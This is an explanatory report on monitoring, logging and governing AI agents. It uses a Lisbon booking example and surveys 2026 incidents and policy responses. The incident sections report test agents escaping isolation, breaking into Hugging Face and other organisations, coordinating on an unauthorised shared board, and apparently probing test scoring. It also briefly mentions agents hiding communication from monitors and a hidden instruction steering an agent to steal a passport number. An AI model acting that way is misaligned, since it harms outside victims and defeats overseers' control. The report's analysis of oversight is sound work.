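*Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary by the research centre GovAI, compares real-time monitoring to how social media companies filter abusive posts. The comparison has limits because an agent's payment may go through immediately, whereas a company can still delete a post after a few people have seen it.

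In 2025 Chan and colleagues extended the idea in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* to shared systems outside any single agent. Such systems could link an agent to the person responsible for it, govern how agents deal with one another, and help people detect and undo harmful actions. They need to be shared because an identifier is useful on the Lisbon trip, for example, only if the airline's website can read it.

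By 2026 there was broad agreement on the main measures. The companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents. Several resemble items on OpenAI's 2023 list, including auditability, interruptibility and human oversight. The ten also include stability when many agents interact and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs.

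Despite this agreement, developers have disclosed little about the safety of their agents. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no published data from third-party tests. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 64% of the fields for safety information were empty for browser agents, 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents.

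An empty field doesn't prove that the developer skipped a test, and a report on the underlying model may cover some of the same risks. But customers knew least about browser agents, which had the highest levels of autonomy in the index.

### Deciding which agents need watching

Developers can't check every action equally closely, so they need a way to decide which ones to check most closely. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published by Partnership on AI in September 2025, proposes one. Its thirteen authors include people from OpenAI, Microsoft, GitHub and several research institutes. They define real-time failure detection as automated monitoring of an agent's behaviour as it happens, which flags anomalies and either stops the agent or calls in a human.

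The framework covers agents that act autonomously over several steps, which are levels 3 to 5 on its scale. The need for monitoring depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, how reversible they are, and what the agent's design allows it to do (its affordances).

| Factor | Greater need for monitoring | Less need |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Has access to sensitive personal or financial data; could create legal liability through what it communicates; works in a regulated high-risk field; affects someone's health, safety or wellbeing; can alter critical code or systems | Writes CVs, short biographies or websites; schedules; summarises |
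| Reversibility | Makes payments; deletes or overwrites data; sends messages | Uses outside services that allow cancellation under some conditions; works in a test environment |
| Affordances | Chooses and combines tools as it goes; remembers earlier sessions; reasons and plans at length | Follows a fixed workflow with predefined tools; has only episodic memory |

No single check catches everything, so the authors recommend checks before an action, during it and across several steps. They also note that failure detection has reduced harm in safety-critical industries. This comparison supports the general idea, but an industrial sensor usually measures a known quantity, such as pressure, while a monitor for agents may have to judge whether a purchase makes sense.

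Partnership on AI's framework is more useful than a blanket rule that a human should oversee every agent, which soon becomes impractical. But it has no scoring system or cut-off, so two companies could classify the same agent differently. Some of its examples also depend on context, since scheduling is low-stakes for a team lunch but not for surgery. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context. Predictability would be worth adding to Partnership on AI's three factors, because an agent that fails in unfamiliar ways needs closer watching than one with a few known faults.

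### The framework applied to the Lisbon trip

The travel agent handles card and passport details, so the stakes are high even though booking a trip sounds routine. It also chooses its own tools. But its actions differ greatly in how easily someone can undo them:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Search for flights | Nothing to undo | Record which sites the agent visited |
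| Send passport details to the airline | No | Confirm that the recipient is the airline |
| Pay €640 for a non-refundable ticket | Hardly | Ask the user to approve the flight and price |
| Reserve a €230 hotel room with free cancellation | Yes, until the deadline | Compare the dates, then tell the user about the deadline |
| Email the conference organisers | No | Show the user the message first |
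| Add the trip to the calendar | Yes | Record the change |

Before the agent pays for the flight, the software can compare the traveller's name, the dates, the recipient and the price with the user's request. Much of this needs no AI, since an ordinary program can calculate that €940 exceeds €900. Checking that the flight arrives in time for the conference takes more judgement, and the user is well placed to make that check when she approves the purchase.

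A check during the action deals with problems that arise halfway through. An agent can sensibly retry a failed search, but if an airline's website stops responding after the agent submits a payment, trying again may buy a second ticket. A monitor should block the second payment until it has established whether the first one went through.

Some failures only become visible when several steps are checked together. An overnight flight can arrive on 4 March while the hotel reservation starts on 3 March, although each booking looks correct alone. Checking steps together can also reveal an attack. If the agent reads the stored passport number, opens an unknown hotel's website and starts filling in a form there, each action might be allowed, but together they suggest that the agent is following a hidden instruction to steal the number.

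The developer can also reduce the need for these checks by limiting what the agent can do. It can give the agent a single-use card with a €900 limit, restrict it to approved booking sites, and let the user enter her own passport details. Srikumar and Nguyen consider such constraints important but not sufficient, because developers must predict failures to design them. A spending limit depends less on such predictions, since it caps the loss whatever the cause. But it can't replace the checks, because the agent could still buy a cheap ticket to the wrong city.

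### Records that don't fit together

A monitor can only use what the software records. Partnership on AI reported in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* (2026) that today's software frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records businesses need for monitoring. This problem is more basic than a shortage of good detection software, because even a perfect detector would miss an approval that nobody recorded.

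According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), raw agent logs are unstructured text with no standard format. The log of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. Tools such as Langfuse can turn this text into searchable records, and some companies have adopted shared naming conventions from the OpenTelemetry project. In *AgentOps Failure Observability*, Pei (2026) proposes a common format that would also preserve evidence of when responsibility passed from one party to another. The proposal is a draft for internet engineers, not an agreed standard.

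The gap widens when several agents work together. If one agent chooses the flight, another books the hotel and a third pays, no single log contains all the reasoning behind the trip, a problem that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reviewed the monitoring and control tools that businesses can buy and found that only 14% covered interactions between agents even partially, and none did so fully. A business could therefore monitor each agent and still not notice that the flight and hotel were booked for different weeks.

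Developers also have to decide how long to keep the records. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that some harms emerge slowly, so logs may need to outlast the agent itself. They mentioned a Google setting under which the company kept logs for only 72 hours. If the traveller discovered at the airport three weeks later that her ticket had the wrong name, such a log would already have been deleted.

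Keeping more records doesn't by itself give anyone a remedy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes a trace, which records an event, from accountability evidence, which connects the event to the authority and policy behind it, the person or company responsible, and a procedure for challenging it. A trace of the Lisbon booking might read "payment of €640, successful". To get her money back, the traveller needs to know whether she approved that price, which rule allowed the agent to pay, who is responsible for the mistake and where to complain. A short record with those facts would help her more than 100,000 tokens of the agent's reasoning would.

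Official guidance is at an early stage. The US standards agency, NIST, held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after deployment and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods (NIST, 2026).

### Cost, false alarms and privacy

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, which is already expensive. Costs add up when the monitoring model rereads the whole record after every step, as the agent's own model does. Suppose each of the trip's fifty steps adds 2,000 tokens to the record. At $3 per million tokens, a monitor that rereads the record after every step takes in 2.55 million tokens and costs $7.65, while one that reads it once at the end takes in 100,000 tokens and costs $0.30. (Discounts for repeated text would lower both the agent's bill and the monitor's.) However, a single reading at the end comes too late to stop the agent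 from buying the ticket.

Srikumar and Nguyen say that a bank would find it impractical to store and process every step its agents take. Storage alone seems affordable for text, since the records of 10,000 such trips would fill only a few gigabytes. But IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Cisco's monitoring business, Splunk, 57% said collecting monitoring data cost more than the infrastructure they were monitoring. Splunk sells products meant to control such costs, so it has an interest in that finding.

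Simple checks can be very fast. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before the agent carried it out added less than ten milliseconds. At that rate, fifty checks would delay the Lisbon trip by less than half a second. The checks also produced records that nobody can secretly alter, because each record contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it. Developers can run simple checks first and reserve the monitoring model, which needs more computing power, for cases that simple rules can't settle. Anthropic's newer classifiers similarly use little computing power to screen all traffic and examine only suspicious exchanges closely.

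False alarms compound in the same way as errors. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, about 40% of fifty-step trips will have at least one false alarm. A company arranging 10,000 trips a day would have to deal with 5,000 false alarms, which would take 167 hours of work at two minutes each. If the monitor checks only the three actions in the table that are hard to undo, about 3% of trips have a false alarm and the work falls to ten hours a day.

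People who see too many alarms may also stop taking them seriously. Srikumar and Nguyen cite cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and regularly miss important ones. If an agent asks the traveller to approve every click, she will probably start approving without reading. A single request that shows the flight, the price and the lack of a refund is much more likely to get her attention.

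Srikumar and Nguyen therefore recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and recording only what is useful. They also mention sampling, which network engineers use when they log one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works for learning what an agent usually does, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments, since at that rate 999 out of 1,000 would go unrecorded. A travel company could sample searches but should record every payment.

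Privacy is another reason to be selective about what is recorded. A complete record of the trip contains the traveller's passport number, her movements and perhaps emails from people who never agreed to use an agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same conflict for a medical agent, which must be auditable because its errors could be catastrophic, even though the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Better engineering can hide a passport number from most staff, but somebody still has to decide who may see it and for how long.

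*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring may also put pressure on agents to hide their communication when a constraint conflicts with their objective. A check on the payment itself is less vulnerable to such concealment because the agent must reveal the recipient and the amount to complete the purchase.

### Which model practices carry over to agents

Providers don't have to start again for agents, but many practices need to cover the tools and permissions as well as the model.

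| Practice | For a model that answers | For an agent that acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Tests, limits and safeguards of the model | The same, plus tools, permissions and rules for asking the user | Carries over |
| Staged access | More users at each stage | More users or more permissions at each stage | Carries over |
| Incident reports | Question, answer and model version | The same, plus actions, tool results and approvals | Carries over |
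| Testing before release | Mostly scores for answers | Whole tasks, including side effects and recovery from errors | Needs changing |
| Filters | Block forbidden content | Also compare actions with what the user authorised | Needs changing |
| Monitoring | Often looks for misuse after the answer | Can stop an action before it takes effect | Needs changing |
| Withdrawal | Block access or restore an older version | Also deal with unfinished tasks and reverse completed actions | Needs changing |
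| Least privilege | Hardly relevant without tools | Limits on spending, data and tools | New |
| Approval of actions | The reader decides whether to act | The agent asks before taking steps that are hard to undo | New |
| Agent identifiers | Rarely needed | Tell other parties that an agent is acting and for whom | New |
| Checks on interacting agents | Rarely needed | Look for errors that spread from one agent to another | New |

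Staged access may work better for agents than it did for GPT-2, because a company can withdraw an agent's permissions, while OpenAI couldn't take back the weights it had published. A travel company, for example, could limit its agent to searching for the first month, then let it make cancellable reservations, and only later let it pay. If the agent starts booking the wrong dates, the company can limit it to searching again, and customers can still use it for that.

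Incident reports serve the same purpose for agents, but investigators need more material. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites Ezell and colleagues (2025), who say investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools involved. For the Lisbon trip, that material could be spread among the model's provider, the travel company, the airline and a payment firm. Contracts like those that settle who investigates a wrong answer from the clinic's assistant would need to include these outside services too.

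Withdrawal becomes harder because stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. If a travel company shuts its agent down after the agent has cancelled a flight but before it has booked the replacement, the traveller has no flight. A safe shutdown therefore needs a list of unfinished tasks and someone to complete or reverse them. The provider of the underlying model can't do this alone, since it may not know which airline the agent was dealing with.

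The companies that an agent deals with can also limit what it does, a role they didn't have with chatbots. Even an agent that someone runs privately from published weights needs an airline to issue a ticket and a bank to release the money, and either can refuse. Agent identifiers would help these companies apply suitable rules, but the University of Cambridge reports that most agents don't disclose that they are AI and that no established standards govern their behaviour on the web. A bank can still cap payments or require confirmation without knowing whether a person or an agent sent the request.

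## Risks during testing and internal use

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was only testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had no choice about dealing with them, whereas an airline or a bank can turn away an AI agent it doesn't trust.

Release was a sensible time to make the main safety decision about a model that only answered questions, because until then its answers reached only a few testers who knew not to act on them. An agent can cause harm earlier, because a developer has to let it act in order to train it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times with working tools, and training favours the attempts that score well. Testers then give it hard tasks, sometimes with its safeguards switched off to find out what it can do. Later, staff may connect it to the company's code and messages. If its isolation is flawed or a permission is too broad, it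 can affect people who have never heard of it. It may also be more capable than anything on the market, and nobody has finished checking how it behaves.

### The argument before the incidents

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which later tested GPT-6 Astra, argued for governing how companies use their own models internally. It reasoned that a company with a model that is good at AI research may gain more by using it to build the next model than by selling it, and that outsiders may not know the model exists. Apollo warned that a model with aims its developers didn't intend could help build its successors faster than staff could check the work. It also warned that even a model that did exactly as it was told could give the company so much economic and political power that nobody outside could restrain it.

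Apollo therefore wanted companies to extend their safety frameworks to internal use. Companies would decide in advance who could use a new model and for what, set up a body to oversee internal use, and share selected information with governments.

In 2025 this case rested mostly on reasoning. The incidents of 2026 support it only partly, because they came from agents in tests and training and none shows a model shaping its successors. The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is more direct. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The researchers believed that help from AI explained much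 of the speedup.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI removed the usual safeguards from the models in its July test because it expected them to stay in an isolated environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. But the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

METR reported on 26 August, after an independent investigation, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

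The agents got into Hugging Face's data processing systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. This delay is at least as worrying as the failed isolation, because a developer can't stop an attack it hasn't noticed.

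METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they were after a good score, which is what training rewards, and they broke into another company to get it. That is less sinister than a plan to harm Hugging Face, but developers score their models constantly, so the same motive could arise in almost any test. (Investigators have to infer motives from what agents write and do, so this finding is less certain than the message counts.)

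### Other tests that reached outsiders

Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations, which the company declined to name. Anadolu Agency reported that the cases dated back to April, and that in one, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. By the end of September, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted four cases of unauthorised access by Anthropic's models.

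If each of the first three break-ins came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs. A company that watched 1,000 runs closely would have had about a 2% chance of seeing one. Searching old records is therefore worthwhile, but the three organisations learned about the break-ins from such a search only after they had happened.

KTVU lists similar cases at Meta and Google:

| Developer | Date of the incident | Date of disclosure | What led to the disclosure |
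|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | A review of past evaluation runs |
| Meta | Not given | 5 August | Not given |
| Google | May | 18 September | An inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal* |

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies. Google disclosed this about four months later, and only after a newspaper had asked.

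Meta's case complicates the usual call for more outside testing. Its model escaped while Irregular, the security laboratory that also tested Astra, was testing it. Meta blamed a configuration error. Outside testers can find dangers that a developer misses, but each is also another place from which an unreleased model can escape. They need containment as good as the developer's, which a small laboratory may struggle to afford.

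When developers leave out details of an incident, its victims can't always supply them. In September, agents tried to break into a Canadian government website. Researchers at Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, saw tactics that resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but said they could not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

### OpenAI's safeguards from training onwards

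After the July attack, OpenAI cut many of the connections through which a model in training might reach the internet. It kept some for purposes such as logging, then used AI agents to look for weaknesses in them. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It resumed in October and now trains these models without internet access.

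During the halt, on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance already recommended one before a frontier model's development, but OpenAI's version also applies during training, which makes sense because a model can acquire new abilities partway through a run. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such a case as rigorous as an aircraft manufacturer's, since each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted. For now, it offers guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation.

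OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. All three stages combine training the model to behave well, isolating it, blocking harmful actions and monitoring it, but the balance between these protections changes from stage to stage.

During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation. It keeps models off the live internet and puts several barriers around them, because it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that a single isolated environment can't restrain a highly capable model. Isolation becomes much less useful once staff start working with the model, because they may give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. OpenAI then depends more on the model's behaviour and on real-time monitoring for attempts to bypass restrictions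 or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. In this respect, internal deployment is harder to secure than research, because much of a model's usefulness to staff depends on this dangerous access.

OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The switch is in the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build one into an experiment. If 1,200 agents each took one action every five seconds, they could still take 8,400 actions in those 35 seconds. The switch also saves time only after a person or a monitor has noticed that something is wrong, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only a week after it had ended.

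### What Anthropic has delayed

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what his company had done voluntarily and what he wanted Congress to require. Many headlines reduced this to a six-week delay of Anthropic's next model. CyberScoop's report, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, attaches the six weeks to the model's public release. The passages that Johnson quotes from the essay, together with the account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, show three separate delays:

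| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Amodei's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment |
| Full internal deployment of a frontier model | No period given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |

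Only the six-week delay concerns a model that Anthropic has not trained yet. The other two concern existing models, and customers kept the ones they had. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as recently as 9 November.

The delays also address different dangers. Pausing general release protects outsiders from malicious customers but does nothing about an agent that oversteps inside the company. Limiting internal use directly addresses that second danger, though it attracted the least attention. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and that he will extend it if he isn't satisfied by January.

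Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety and security projects. Dozens of technical employees had already switched, and more than 100 others were to follow, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement. He says today's models can't do this but may be able to soon.

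For a company that trains a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 50% to 75%. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Two weeks would give staff time to study a model before it starts changing the code and experiments behind its successor. But Apollo found three days too short for firm conclusions about Astra's alignment, and it's doubtful that 14 would be enough for a model whose work will shape the next one.

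### A voluntary accord and a proposed law

The White House accord of 29 September also covers the period before release. Its signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and to ensure that the models don't hack into systems, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company also promised internal checks, outside evaluation, and an independent board committee to oversee the controls.

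These commitments are useful, and the one on hacking responds to what had just happened. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

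Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic and asked for much more two months later:

| | White House accord | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None, though it mentions possible future laws | Legislation by Congress |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator working with the company | Government agencies or testers they license, plus evaluators inside the company |
| Training and internal use | The company monitors its own models | The company assesses the risks beforehand |
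| Response to an unacceptable risk | The company fixes it, overseen by its board committee | Regulators can block release, training or internal use |
| Using a new model to build its successor | No limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |

Anthropic's CEO had already asked for mandatory testing in June, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists loss of control and automated research among the risks he wanted tests to cover. The power to block internal use is the most important difference from the accord. Gottheimer and Lawler's November bill ties review to a model's first release or a later modification, so it seems to exclude models that developers use only internally. Such a review would not have covered the July attack.

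Amodei argues for compulsion because one careless company can endanger the public even if every other developer follows good practice. This argument is convincing for agents that can break into other people's systems, because the victims have no say in what developers test. But a competent regulator would be hard to find. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that the federal testing centre, CAISSI, could decide when a pause is warranted. CAISSI has a small budget and no permanent head, so it could hardly supervise training inside several of the world's richest companies.

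### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the largest laboratories can afford many lawyers and would write rules that shut everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, voiced a similar suspicion before the proposal was made. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and thought the company's leaders meant what they said.

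Even a sincere proposal can protect the companies that make it, depending on the rule. Audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators have fixed costs, which are harder for a new competitor to bear than for Anthropic. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier has the opposite effect, because it holds back whoever is ahead and lets others catch up. A firm like Argil would probably avoid both burdens unless it started training frontier models. Leaving internal use unregulated can also entrench the leaders, as Apollo warned, because they can keep their best research tools from everyone else.

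### Lost time for defenders

Holding a model back also delays its use for defence. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools against carelessly built or malicious AI. OpenAI used agents to find the weaknesses in its training environments, and Anthropic credits AI for discoveries on the scale of its 18,000 security issues. If a regulator had banned all internal use of the models doing this work, some of those weaknesses would probably have gone unfixed for longer.

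Anthropic's exemption for safety and security work is meant to avoid that loss. The exemption makes sense, but it doesn't remove the danger to outsiders. An agent that searches a company's systems for flaws needs the same skills that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face, and it may also get access to sensitive systems. A regulator would do better to approve specific uses under specific controls than to assume that all work labelled "safety" is harmless.

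### Secrecy and proof

Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from the companies. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlighted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The blogger thezvi supports the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but says that evaluators haven't received the full access promised because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game.

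Better security makes this conflict worse. Anthropic's restricted clusters are meant to protect the weights and the company's research methods from theft, and every outside evaluator with deep access is one more person who could leak them. That risk justifies vetting evaluators and having them work on the company's premises, but it doesn't justify letting the company choose what they see.

The delays are hard to check. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software blogger at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin in January, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because its share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The prospectus is some evidence of a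 delay, but it doesn't show whether the extra weeks made the model safer.

OpenAI's alternative has a similar weakness. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures because they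 come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Some internal promises are easier to check than others. An evaluator with access to usage records could see whether a capabilities team ran a new model during its first 14 days. It takes judgement to decide whether a safety team's project was about safety, since better methods for training obedient agents may also make the agents more capable. The evaluator would need to read the project's plans and results, which are among the things a company most wants to keep secret.
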